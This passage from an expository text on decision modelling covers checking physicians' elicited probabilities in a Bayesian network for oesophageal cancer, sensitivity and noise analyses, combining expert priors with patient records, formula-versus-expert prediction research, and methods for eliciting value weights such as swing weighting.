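The new distribution still adds up to 100%, and the physicians supplied one number instead of four. Trends produced 241 of the 900 probabilities. However, an error in the first distribution can carry over to the second. Van der Gaag and colleagues could compare 23 of the 65 trends with patient records, and 9 matched in both direction and size. Many of these comparisons were based on very few patients, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

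### Checking the numbers

The records of 156 patients were too few to build the network but useful for checking it. Van der Gaag and colleagues could estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities from the records, each with a 95% confidence interval. The physicians' number lay inside the interval for 250 of the 368, or 68%.

If every number had been exactly right, about 350 should have fallen inside their intervals. But the formula used for the intervals works poorly in small samples. For example, when none of the relevant patients had a feature, it gives an interval of zero width, so an assessment of 2% counts as a miss. However, the intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average, which made it easy for a number to fall inside. One interval, based on five patients, ran from 17 to 100%. The patients also came from the physicians' own hospital. The comparison therefore suggests only that most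 of the numbers are in roughly the right range.

The printed scale may have influenced the answers. Of the probabilities that the physicians gave directly, 63% were exactly at one of the scale's seven marks, and six of the ten most common answers were marks. However, most of the answers at marks were 0 or 100%, which the physicians may well have meant. Of the other direct answers, 20% were at a mark. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) say in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* that most of the numbers were rounded to multiples of 5%. If so, the 20% isn't striking, because 5 of the 19 multiples of 5% between 0 and 100% are marks.

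As a stronger test of the whole network, van der Gaag and colleagues entered each patient's symptoms and test results, and compared the most probable of six stages with the stage in the records. The two initially matched for only 80 of the 156 patients (51%). The physicians then found that the recorded stage was wrong for 10 patients, and that some records mixed findings from before and after surgery. The network also lacked variables for some tests that physicians had used to detect spread to the lymph nodes. The stages matched for 132 patients (85%) after van der Gaag and colleagues corrected the records, added three variables and entered some missing findings.

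The 85% probably overstates how well the network would do on new patients, because Van der Gaag and colleagues used the same 156 patients to find the problems and test the repairs. They limited this bias by examining every record, including those where the network had been right. The improvement came from better records and a more complete network, not from asking the physicians for better numbers, so poor performance isn't always a sign of poor elicitation.

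Choosing a treatment requires value weights as well as a correct stage, because surgery aims to prolong life, while a prosthesis only makes swallowing easier, and both can have serious complications.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis identifies the few numbers that deserve more of the experts' time. The analyst changes one number, keeps the others fixed and recomputes the output. (If the variable has more than two values, the analyst rescales the other probabilities in that distribution so that they still add up to 1.) For any number x in the network, the output always has the form

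(a × x + b) / (c × x + d)

so a few computations are enough to find the whole curve.

In the clinic's network, let x be the probability of crackles in patients with neither disease, which the specialist put at 5%. The risk of pneumonia for a patient with crackles is 0.0252 / (0.0579 + 0.864x). This is 25% at the specialist's value, 34% if x is 2% and 17% if x is 10%. Raising the probability of crackles in patients with both diseases from 50% to 100% increases the risk only from 24% to 26%, because so few patients have both.

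But the result depends on what the physician knows about the patient. If the patient has heart failure, the first number has no effect, while changing the second from 50 to 100% raises the risk of pneumonia from 6 to 11%, which crosses the 10% threshold for an X-ray. An analyst who ran the analysis only once, without entering heart failure, would have dismissed the second number, even though it can determine whether this patient gets an X-ray.

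Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, found the same on a larger scale in the oesophageal network, which by then had 932 probabilities. Before they entered any patient data, only 206 of these affected the probabilities of the stages. With data from individual patients, as many as 826 did.

They also computed how far each number could move before the most probable stage changed. For one patient, a probability of a scan result could take any value from 0 to 100% without changing the stage. For another, lowering a 5% probability by just 0.2 percentage points changed it, and no physician can judge a probability that finely. The second case is not very alarming, because the probability of the original stage fell by only about 0.3 points. Two stages were nearly tied, which a physician would know from seeing both probabilities but not from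 a component that reported only the top stage.

A steep curve is more worrying than a tie. For one patient, each percentage-point change in the chance that a chest X-ray wrongly shows cancer in the lungs changed the probability of the most advanced stage by about 7 points. Rounding the X-ray figure to the nearest 5% could change the output a great deal.

Coupé and colleagues recommend starting with rough numbers and using sensitivity analysis to decide which to refine. The analyst asks the experts again about the numbers that most affect the network's output, then repeats the analysis until the network works well enough, further refinement isn't worth the effort, or the experts have nothing more to add. Van der Gaag and colleagues told the physicians about this plan in advance to reassure them that rough answers would do.

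### How much error a network tolerates

Changing one number at a time doesn't show what happens when all the numbers are somewhat wrong. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) tested this by adding random noise to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. Even large amounts of noise reduced diagnostic performance only modestly.

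They added the noise to the base-10 logarithm of the odds. At a noise level of 1, a typical change multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 80% might become 98% or 29%. They tested levels up to 3. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that such tests may only be valid at lower levels, before the noise pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1.

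Pradhan and colleagues measured performance by the average probability that the network gave to the truth. This explains part of the tolerance, because random errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) gives an example with patients who have a 70% chance of a disease. System A always says 70%. System B says 100% for a random half of them and 40% for the rest. Both systems give the truth an average probability of 0.58.

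(The calculation is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3.) Yet B is clearly worse, because three in ten of the patients it is certain about don't have the disease. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't a proper score. They also warn that the results may not hold for networks that predict rather than diagnose, or that use few noisy-ORs.

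Oniśko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, used a more practical measure on HEPAR II, which was how often the most probable disease was the right one across 699 real patients. The probabilities in this version came from patient records, and they treated them as correct. Accuracy hardly fell as they added noise to the probabilities up to a level of about 0.2, at which 10% typically becomes 7% or 15%, but it declined steadily beyond that.

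*Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) repeated the older test on HEPAR II. The average probability of the right disease rose with the noise, even though the ranking of the diseases changed for individual patients. This is good evidence that the older measure made networks look more tolerant of noise than they are.

Rounding does little damage, with one exception. Oniśko and Druzdzel rounded all of HEPAR II's numbers to coarser and coarser scales, first keeping the zeros that this created and then replacing them with tiny probabilities such as 0.001:

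| Values allowed | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with tiny values instead |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Every 10% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Every 20% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 50 and 100% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 and 100% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

A probability of zero is harmful because no later evidence can raise it. If the clinic's specialist had rounded the 4% for pneumonia down to zero, the network would rule out pneumonia whatever the physician found. The physicians in the oesophageal study gave 312 zeros. The definitions of the stages account for 120 of them, but the other 192 are worth checking because the scale used the same mark for "almost impossible" and "impossible".

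Experts' errors also tend to lean in one direction, unlike random noise. In both of their studies, Oniśko and Druzdzel found that overconfident numbers, pushed towards 0 and 100%, did less harm than random noise, while underconfident numbers did the most. This is only limited reassurance about overconfidence, because their overconfident noise changed the numbers less. At a noise level of 1, it typically turns a 10/90 split into 1/99, while the underconfident version turns it into 53/47. They also counted only whether the right disease came first, which misses cases where overconfidence leaves the order unchanged but puts a patient on the wrong side of a 10% threshold.

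Physicians' errors can be far larger than the ones these networks tolerated. For the smoker with a cough, the typical practitioner in Morgan and colleagues' study gave odds of pneumonia that were between 5 and 12 times too high. A noise level of 0.2 typically changes the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

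## Elicited and learned parameters compared

An analyst who has both an expert's estimate and some records has to decide how much to trust each. For a single probability, the answer depends on how wrong the expert is and how many cases the records hold. Call the true probability p. In a random sample of n cases, the observed frequency is correct on average and has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. An expert who is off by b has a squared error of b². The records therefore become more accurate than the expert once

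n > p(1 − p) / b²

If p is 0.2 and the expert is off by 10 percentage points, the estimate from the records becomes more accurate than the expert's after 16 cases (0.16 / 0.01). This takes 64 cases if the expert is off by 5 points, and 400 if the expert is off by 2.

Experts can be much further off than that. The typical practitioner in Morgan and colleagues' study gave the coughing smoker an 80% chance of pneumonia. If the true figure is one in three, which fits the published evidence, the break-even point is a single patient. The frequency from two similar patients would be more accurate on average than the practitioner's estimate, even though it can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

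### What the formula leaves out

The n in the formula counts only the cases that match the question. In the clinic's invented network, 4 patients in 1,000 have both pneumonia and heart failure, and 73% of those have crackles. The clinic needs 20 such patients to estimate that 73% better than an expert who is off by 10 points, so it would have to see about 5,000 coughing patients. The oesophageal cancer network had the same problem, since its 156 patients allowed estimates for only 368 of the 900 probabilities.

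The formula also assumes that the records are a random sample of the cases of interest. If they aren't, collecting more cases won't remove the bias, and an expert whose error is smaller than that bias will remain more accurate. Among Groeneveld's preselected patients, 12% had pneumonia, compared with 4% of Ebell's American outpatients. An expert who guessed 10% for the American clinics would have been off by 6 percentage points, but an estimate from a million patients like Groeneveld's would still have been off by 8.

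Records also become less representative when conditions change. After a new vaccine is introduced, for example, last year's patients no longer resemble this year's. An expert who knows about the vaccine can adjust the estimate, although not necessarily by the right amount.

The analyst doesn't know b for the question at hand and can only estimate it roughly from the expert's errors on calibration questions. For a model with many parameters, it is more practical to build one version with elicited parameters and another with learned ones, then compare their predictions on the same cases. This comparison works only for matters of fact, because records of outcomes don't contain value weights.

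### A pneumonia model from 36 invented cases

One such comparison used a pneumonia model that Miettinen and colleagues published in 2008. They invented 36 cases described by 25 diagnostic indicators, and 22 clinical experts independently gave each case a probability of pneumonia. The researchers fitted a formula to the median answer for each case. Like van Vugt's, it is a formula in which each indicator adds to or subtracts from a score. They dropped the indicators that hardly changed the score, which left 14.

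*Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia* (Held, Sabanes Bové and colleagues, 2012) tested this expert model on patients who had gone to Swiss general practitioners with a cough and fever. Of 621 patients, 127 (20.5%) had pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The researchers could use 490 patients for the comparison, after filling in one indicator accidentally left out of the first version of their questionnaire.

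The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well each model ranked the patients. The curve plots the share of pneumonia cases the model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. For yes-or-no outcomes, the area equals the C-statistic, the chance that a patient with pneumonia has a higher predicted risk than a patient without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the patients, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it. The Brier score, where lower is better, also depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

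Testing a learned model on the same patients it was fitted to would give it an unfair advantage, so Held and colleagues used cross-validation. They left out one patient, fitted the model to the others, predicted the omitted patient's risk, and repeated this for every patient. Without cross-validation, the learned model's AUC would have been 0.765 instead of 0.695.

| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
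| Expert model, unchanged | 0.633 | 0.246 |
| Expert model, rescaled | 0.616 | 0.164 |
| Learned from the patients | 0.695 | 0.149 |
| Expert model as a prior, updated with the patients | 0.707 | 0.146 |
| The same 20.5% risk for everyone | 0.5 | 0.163 |

The unchanged expert model did badly. It scored 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every patient a 50% risk. Its probabilities were far too extreme. Held and colleagues fitted a line to the log-odds and got a slope of 0.11, when a well-calibrated model would have a slope of about 1. According to this line, patients the expert model put at 90% risk had a risk of about 28%, and those it put at 1% had a risk of about 15%.

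Rescaling the model with this line cut the Brier score by a third. But the result was no better than giving everyone the average risk, so on this measure the experts' 14 indicators had added nothing. (Rescaling doesn't change how a model ranks patients. The AUC fell slightly only because cross-validation used a slightly different line for each patient.)

### Whether the experts or the fitting failed

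Much of the fault probably lies in how the researchers turned the experts' answers into a formula. Four of the 14 indicators also had a squared term, so the formula had 18 coefficients and a constant. The researchers estimated these 19 numbers from only 36 medians. With so few cases, a coefficient can take almost any value if the others compensate.

Some of the expert model's coefficients seem to have the wrong sign. Signs of an upper respiratory infection, such as a cold, raise the risk of pneumonia in the expert model (1.23) but lower it in the model learned from the Swiss patients (−0.61). The learned coefficient agrees with van Vugt's model, where the absence of a runny nose raises the risk. Prolonged breathing out lowers the risk in the expert model (−1.40) and slightly raises it in the learned one (0.16). It seems more likely that the fitting produced these signs than that 22 clinicians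 believed all of them.

Held and colleagues add that the invented cases were mostly low-risk, while pneumonia was unusually common among the Swiss patients. That could explain why the predictions were too low overall, but not why they were so spread out. The experts may also have exaggerated the risks, as Morgan's practitioners did. Held and colleagues tested only the formula, so separating these explanations would require asking the experts about the Swiss patients directly.

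The comparison favours the learned model in another way, because cross-validation tested it on patients from the same practices that supplied its data. Learned models also do worse on patients from elsewhere, as Groeneveld's did on the American outpatients.

The combined model, which used the experts' estimates as a prior, had the best scores in the table, but by a small margin. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.644 to 0.763, and the learned model's runs from 0.632 to 0.752. With 490 patients, the data influenced the combined model much more than the experts' estimates did. For dullness when the doctor taps the chest, the coefficient was 0.84 in the expert model, 1.60 in the learned model and 1.44 in the combined model.

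### Elicited arrows and learned probabilities

Experts can also supply only a network's arrows, with the probabilities learned from data. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2021) compared three sets of arrows on data from 11,739 households. The outcome was whether the household had enough to eat over the past year, and the 14 other variables included employment, refugee status and access to water.

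The experts were local residents who advised the research unit. For each variable, the interviewer asked them to imagine knowing everything else about a household except one fact, and to say whether learning that fact would change their belief about the variable. The residents' answers determined the first set of arrows. An algorithm drew a second set from the data alone, and a third came from refining the residents' arrows with the data. Eyre and colleagues estimated the probabilities for all three networks from the records, so the study provides no evidence about elicited probabilities.

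In cross-validation, the Brier score was 0.1321 with the residents' arrows, 0.0851 with the learned ones and 0.0846 with the combination. In one test sample, about 10% of households had not had enough to eat, so giving every household that risk would score about 0.087. The residents' network was clearly worse than this, and the other two were barely better. By another measure, only the combined network improved on the overall frequency. The algorithm had drawn its arrows using all the households, including those that later served as test cases, which favours the learned and combined networks.

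The residents' network had many more arrows than the learned one, so its tables were larger and had fewer households behind each probability, which tends to produce extreme values. That may explain most of its poor Brier score, because it was no worse at sorting households. In the same test sample, it correctly flagged 79 of the 113 households without enough food and wrongly flagged 492 others, while the learned network correctly flagged 71 and wrongly flagged 508. This is only one random split, but it suggests that the residents' arrows needed more data or smoother tables, and it doesn't necessarily mean that different residents were needed.

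The arrows were also open to dispute. Eyre and colleagues asked a new group of residents about 34 consequences of the network, and the group rejected 11. For example, the first group had thought that the gender of the head of the household affected nothing else, but the second group disagreed.

Recent comparisons give similar results but are less informative. In *Behavioural Analytics* (2025), two networks with learned arrows predicted British MPs' Brexit votes slightly better than one specified by experts, though the paper calls this result inconclusive. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures* (2025) combines data with answers about the arrows from a simulated expert who is right 90% of the time. Asking more questions improved the network, and questions chosen by an algorithm for their expected value helped more than random ones. A more reliable expert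 also helped more, but real experts' reliability is harder to know.

Many builders already divide the work this way. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* found that experts helped build the structure of about two thirds of the networks it reviewed, and that about two thirds of the parameters came from data.

### Formulas against case-by-case judgment

A much older line of research compares formulas with experts who judge each case themselves from the same information. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the first such studies in a 1954 book and found that the formulas did better. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies, on a wide range of outcomes, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*. The formula almost always did at least as well as the experts.

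Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas had a modest average advantage, being about 10% more accurate than clinical judgment. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Formulas might predict better than experts because they use better weights or because they apply the same weights every time. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes separated these explanations by testing three kinds of formula with deliberately poor weights. The first was a model of the judge, a formula fitted to an expert's past predictions. The second used random weights, with only their signs set in advance. The third put all the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows the correlation between predictions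 and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows the results for weights fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
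| The same grades, by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The model of the judge was more accurate than the judge in every row, so judges lose accuracy by applying their own weights inconsistently. However, random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better. The judges' weights therefore seem to have contained little useful information beyond their signs, which weakens the case for eliciting precise weights.

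Equal weights even beat fitted ones in three of the four rows. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The psychologists' task had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, and there the fitted weights did much better. The grades came from 90 students with 10 variables each, or 9 students per variable. Miettinen's formula had two invented cases per coefficient, which is very few, although the rule doesn't carry over exactly because a median of 22 opinions is less noisy than a single patient's outcome.

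The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums usually rank cases in much the same way. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though the weights are swapped. The correlation is even higher if X and Y tend to rise together. A wrong sign matters far more, since X + 2Y and X − 2Y have a correlation of −0.6. This is one reason the pneumonia model's reversed signs are more worrying than the size of its coefficients.

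Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant variables but bad at combining them. His clearest evidence is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the same doctors' coded features did.

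### Random weights in hiring

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with random weights on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well these overall ratings and formulas combining the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

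| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights for the sample | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Yu and Kuncel drew 10,000 sets of random positive weights. When they applied the same set to every candidate, it beat the psychologists 77% of the time at Company A and every time in both samples from Company B. When they gave each candidate a new set, the average correlation fell by half or more. At Company B, it fell to about the same level as the psychologists' own, as one would expect if the psychologists weighed the dimensions differently from one candidate to the next.

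The psychologists' knowledge still mattered, because the formulas used their ratings of the seven dimensions. They may also have known things about the candidates that the ratings left out, but if so, it didn't help them enough to beat the formulas as a group. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to tell whether some psychologists did better than the formulas.

The standard argument for overruling a formula relies on the "broken-leg" cue, named after an example of Meehl's. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such cases, but argue that the cases are rare and that people think they see them too often, so the mistaken exceptions outweigh the good ones.

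Most of these studies measure only how well a method ranks people. Dawes defends this by saying that most social choices involve picking the best from a group, as in student admissions. His defense doesn't cover the clinic's X-ray rule, which compares each patient's risk with a fixed threshold of 10%. A sum of equally weighted signs could rank the patients well, but an analyst would still need outcomes, or an expert's estimate of the overall frequency, to turn the sum into a probability.

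This research counts against letting experts judge each case, but much less against eliciting parameters from them, because the component applies a stated parameter in the same way to every case. The analyst's questions still matter. The invented pneumonia cases required experts to combine many findings in their heads, which people do badly. Experts are better at saying which signs matter, in which direction and roughly how much.

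### Adding records to an expert's estimate

The analyst can combine both sources by entering the prior as extra cases, as with the specialist whose judgement counted as 20 imaginary patients. If an expert's estimate is 0.2 and the analyst decides to weight it as 20 cases, it counts as 4 events in 20. If the records contain 9 events in 30 real cases, the combined estimate is (4 + 9) / (20 + 30) = 0.26. This lies between the expert's 0.2 and the recorded 0.3, and is closer to the recorded rate because the records contain more cases.

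The break-even formula also implies that an expert who is off by b is as accurate as an estimate from p(1 − p)/b² real cases. Counting the expert's estimate as that many imaginary cases gives the best combined estimate. If p is 0.2 and the expert is off by 10 points, the expert's estimate counts as 16 cases. If there are also 16 real cases, each source alone has a typical error of 10 points, and combining them reduces the error to about 7.

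This gives a way to check an expert's confidence. The more confident of the two lung specialists estimated 10%, with a range that counted as data from 200 patients. That weight is right only if her typical error is about 2 percentage points. If her answers to calibration questions were usually off by 6 points, her estimate should count as data from 25 patients. The same arithmetic applies to a prior from a language model.

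Combining elicited and learned parameters helps because the errors in a random sample are unrelated to the experts' errors. A model built only from expert knowledge can repeat the experts' mistakes. *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* reports an example from Gamma Knife radiosurgery, a form of radiation treatment.

The benefit of a prior shrinks as records accumulate. Kraisangka (2019), in *Application of Bayesian networks to risk assessment*, trained networks on small samples, with and without a prior. On a set of census records, the prior raised accuracy from 71.0% to 78.7% with 300 training records, and from 79.9% to 81.5% with 1,000. On a data set about nursery school applications, the gain fell from 8.1 percentage points to 0.4. These gains are probably larger than a real expert would provide, because Kraisangka simulated the expert by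 learning probabilities from the full data set, including the test records, and then rounding them.

### Inequalities and unrecorded factors

Experts often find it easier to say that one probability is larger than another than to put a number on either. *Bayesian network approach to multinomial parameter learning using data and expert judgments* (Zhou, Fenton and Neil, 2014) combines such inequalities with data. In its simplest example, a variable has two values, and the more common one has a true probability of 58%. That value occurs only four times in a sample of ten cases, so its observed frequency is 40%. An expert knows which value is more common. The method rules out every probability that contradicts the expert, averages over the rest in light of the data, and arrives at 55%.

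They also tested the method on a network for predicting software defects, with 80 probabilities to learn. Software specialists gave ten judgments, such as that good design and low complexity lead to few defects more than 80% of the time. With these and 20 cases, the method was as accurate as plain frequencies from 320 cases. Some of that advantage came from a weakness of plain frequencies, which do very badly when a row of a table has no cases. When every row started from a neutral prior, frequencies needed 230 cases to match the method. The cases were simulated from a published network, so the study shows that the specialists agreed with that network, not that they were right about real projects.

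Inequalities would suit the pneumonia model. The researchers could have asked the 22 experts whether each sign raises or lowers the risk, and allowed only coefficients that agreed with the answers. However, an inequality imposed this way is as rigid as a probability of zero. If the expert is wrong, no amount of data can correct the error, so an analyst should impose only inequalities that experts are very sure of.

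Sometimes the expert knows about a factor that the records omit. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2016), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Data in Bayesian Networks*, show how to add it without changing the averages that the data support. Suppose the clinic's records put the risk of pneumonia at 4% but don't show which patients came during an influenza outbreak. A specialist says that 20% of patients come during outbreaks and that their risk is 8%. The risk for everyone else then has to be

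(4% − 0.2 × 8%) / 0.8 = 3%

so the analyst doesn't need to ask for it. The same equation can expose a mistake. If the specialist had said 25% instead of 8%, outbreaks alone would account for an overall risk of 5%, which is more than the 4% in the records, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

### When the prior and the data conflict

Averaging makes sense only if the two sources could both be roughly right. The prior of 4 events in 20 cases predicts about 6 events in the next 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. The 9 events in the earlier example are within one standard deviation of that prediction. If the records showed 18 events instead, the result would be about 3.5 standard deviations above it. The combined estimate would still be 22 / 50 = 0.44, but this would be misleading, because the expert's estimate was 0.2 and the rate in the records was 0.6.

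Held and colleagues included a test for conflict between the prior and the data in their pneumonia model. They multiplied the prior's variance by an unknown factor, g, and estimated g along with the coefficients. A value near 1 means the data are about as far from the prior as the prior's uncertainty would suggest. A much larger value indicates a conflict, and it also widens the prior, so the experts' numbers count for less. When Held and colleagues deliberately made the prior too confident by dividing its variance by five, g rose to 3.5. When they multiplied the experts' coefficients by random factors between 0.5 and 2, g rose to 14.5.

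With the real prior, g was 0.79, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.73, so the test found no conflict. It found none even though the model predicted badly, because the 36 invented cases had left the coefficients very uncertain, and a prior that vague is compatible with almost any data. The test can detect experts' wrong numbers only if they are also too confident, so an analyst also needs to test the expert model by itself, as Held and colleagues did.

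A large g also doesn't show which source is wrong. Widening the prior automatically gives the records more weight, which is a mistake if they come from the wrong patients. The analyst can first ask which patients the expert had in mind. The expert may have been thinking of hospital patients, as Oniśko's liver specialist was.

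## Eliciting values and priorities

Value weights have to come from people. An analyst who wants to know how many needless X-rays one missed case of pneumonia is worth can ask them directly or infer the number from their choices. Both routes usually lead to an additive value model, which scores each option on each aim and adds up the scores using value weights:

value of an option = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

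Here v₁ is the option's score on the first aim, from 0 for the worst option under consideration to 1 for the best, and w₁ is the weight of that aim. The weights add up to 1. The model assumes that a gain on one aim is worth the same however the option scores on the others. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, concede that most real choices break this assumption or involve risk. They still recommend the model because it usually gives a good approximation and more complicated ones are often not worth the effort.

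Suppose the clinic can run its X-ray component at three settings, with these invented results for every 1,000 coughing patients:

| Setting | Missed cases | Needless X-rays | Score for missed cases | Score for X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 180 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sparing | 25 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

Each setting that misses fewer cases also orders more needless X-rays, so the choice depends on the weights.

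### Asking people for weights

The quickest method is to ask people to rank the aims, then use a formula to turn the ranks into weights. One formula gives three aims the weights 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Another divides the reciprocals of the ranks (1, 1/2 and 1/3) by their sum, which gives 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one formula to the other.

Ratio weights contain more information than rankings. The person gives the least important aim 10 points and the others points in proportion, so an aim that matters three times as much gets 30. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated people whose stated weights are right on average but contain random errors. Ratio weights led to better decisions than rank-based weights when the errors were small or moderate, and to equally good decisions when the errors were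 large. Both methods led to clearly better decisions than equal weights.

Dawes's equally weighted formulas predicted well, and the difference here probably lies in the options. John and Edwards cite a proof by McClelland that once a decision-maker discards any option that another beats or matches on every aim, the remaining options that do well on one aim tend to do badly on another, as with the clinic's three settings. Equal weights can then lead to a poor choice.

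### A weight depends on its range

A physician who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless X-ray might naturally give missed cases a weight of 0.9 and X-rays a weight of 0.1, but these weights overstate how much worse the physician thinks a missed case is. The 0.9 covers a range of 20 missed cases, so each one counts for 0.045. The 0.1 covers a range of 240 X-rays, so each one counts for about 0.0004. A missed case therefore counts 108 times as much as a needless X-ray, and the cautious setting easily beats the middle setting, 0.9 to 0.73.

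The right weights come from comparing the whole ranges. Avoiding 20 missed cases is worth 20 × 9 = 180 needless X-rays, and the X-ray range is 240, so the weights are 180/420 = 0.43 for missed cases and 240/420 = 0.57 for X-rays. The middle setting now scores highest, at 0.61, ahead of the sparing setting (0.57) and the cautious one (0.43). Missed cases get the smaller weight, even though each is nine times as bad as a needless X-ray, because the settings differ by only 20 of them.

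The weights also have to change when the options change. If the clinic rules out the sparing setting, the ranges shrink to 5 missed cases and 120 X-rays, and the weight for missed cases should fall from 0.43 to 0.27. An analyst who kept the old weights would treat a missed case as being as bad as 18 needless X-rays instead of 9, even though the physicians' views had not changed.

Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who don't know the theory ask only about importance. Swing weighting includes each aim's range in the question. The analyst describes an imaginary option that is worst on every aim, here 25 missed cases and 300 needless X-rays, and asks which aim the person would most like to move from worst to best. A physician who holds the 9-to-1 view would cut the X-rays, because 240 is more than 180. That swing gets 100 points, and the physician then rates the other at 75.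 Dividing each by their total, 175, gives the correct weights of 0.57 and 0.43. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats this as the critical step.

In a trade-off question, the respondent gives the exchange rate directly, for example by saying how many extra needless X-rays they would accept to reduce missed cases from 25 to 5. Pricing out is the same method with money as the unit. For an AI component, it is safer to record the answer as "9 needless X-rays per missed case" than as a weight of 0.43, because the exchange rate stays the same when somebody adds or removes a setting.

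### Inferring weights from choices

The analyst can also show people pairs of options, record which they choose, and find the weights that make those choices most probable. The usual model is a logistic function of the weighted difference between the options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

and a₁ and b₁ are the two options' results on the first aim. If D is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option.

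Suppose option A always misses 10 fewer cases than option B. When A also orders 60 more needless X-rays, a physician picks it 73% of the time. When it orders 120 more, the physician picks it 27% of the time. These percentages correspond to D = 1 and D = −1. If m is the weight of a missed case and x the weight of a needless X-ray, then

10m − 60x = 1
10m − 120x = −1

which gives x = 0.033 and m = 0.3. The physician is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless X-ray, without ever having stated the number. The model also predicts choices that the physician hasn't made yet. If A ordered 180 more X-rays, the physician should pick it only about 5% of the time, and the analyst can check this.

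Only the ratio of the two weights reflects what a physician values, because their size depends mostly on how consistently the physician chooses. A less consistent physician might pick A 62% of the time in one comparison and 38% in the other, which would halve both weights but leave the ratio at 9.

This causes trouble when the analyst pools the choices of people who disagree. Suppose again that half of the physicians count a missed case as 4 needless X-rays and half count it as 14. Option A requires 6 extra X-rays per missed case avoided in one pair of options and 12 in the other, so the second group picks A both times and the first group picks B. The physicians split 50–50 on both pairs, and the fitted weights are both zero, as if nobody cared about missed cases or X-rays. Fitting weights for each physician separately avoids this mistake but takes more questions.

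Some problems offer too few options to infer people's weights from their choices. *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) describes how Edwards helped the Los Angeles school board compare seven desegregation plans on 144 dimensions. Nobody could have inferred 144 weights from choices among seven plans, so the board members stated ratio weights instead.

### Do people know their own weights?

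People's stated weights are a poor guide to what they want if those weights don't match the ones implied by their choices. In a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported serious discrepancies between the two. In one of the studies behind this view, the weights that students said they gave to facts about a stock had a correlation of 0.79 with the weights fitted to their judgments, but for stockbrokers the correlation was only 0.34. Slovic suggested that the stockbrokers' judgments had become automatic, which would be a problem for eliciting weights from experts. Nisbett and Wilson went further in 1977, arguing that people have little access to the causes of their own judgments and explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered.

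John and Edwards concluded in their review that the pessimistic view could no longer be justified. Their best evidence from outside the laboratory is a study of job applicants by Huber and colleagues. A model using the applicants' stated weights identified the job they eventually took for 18 of 30 people, compared with only 9 for a model using weights fitted to their ratings of hypothetical jobs.

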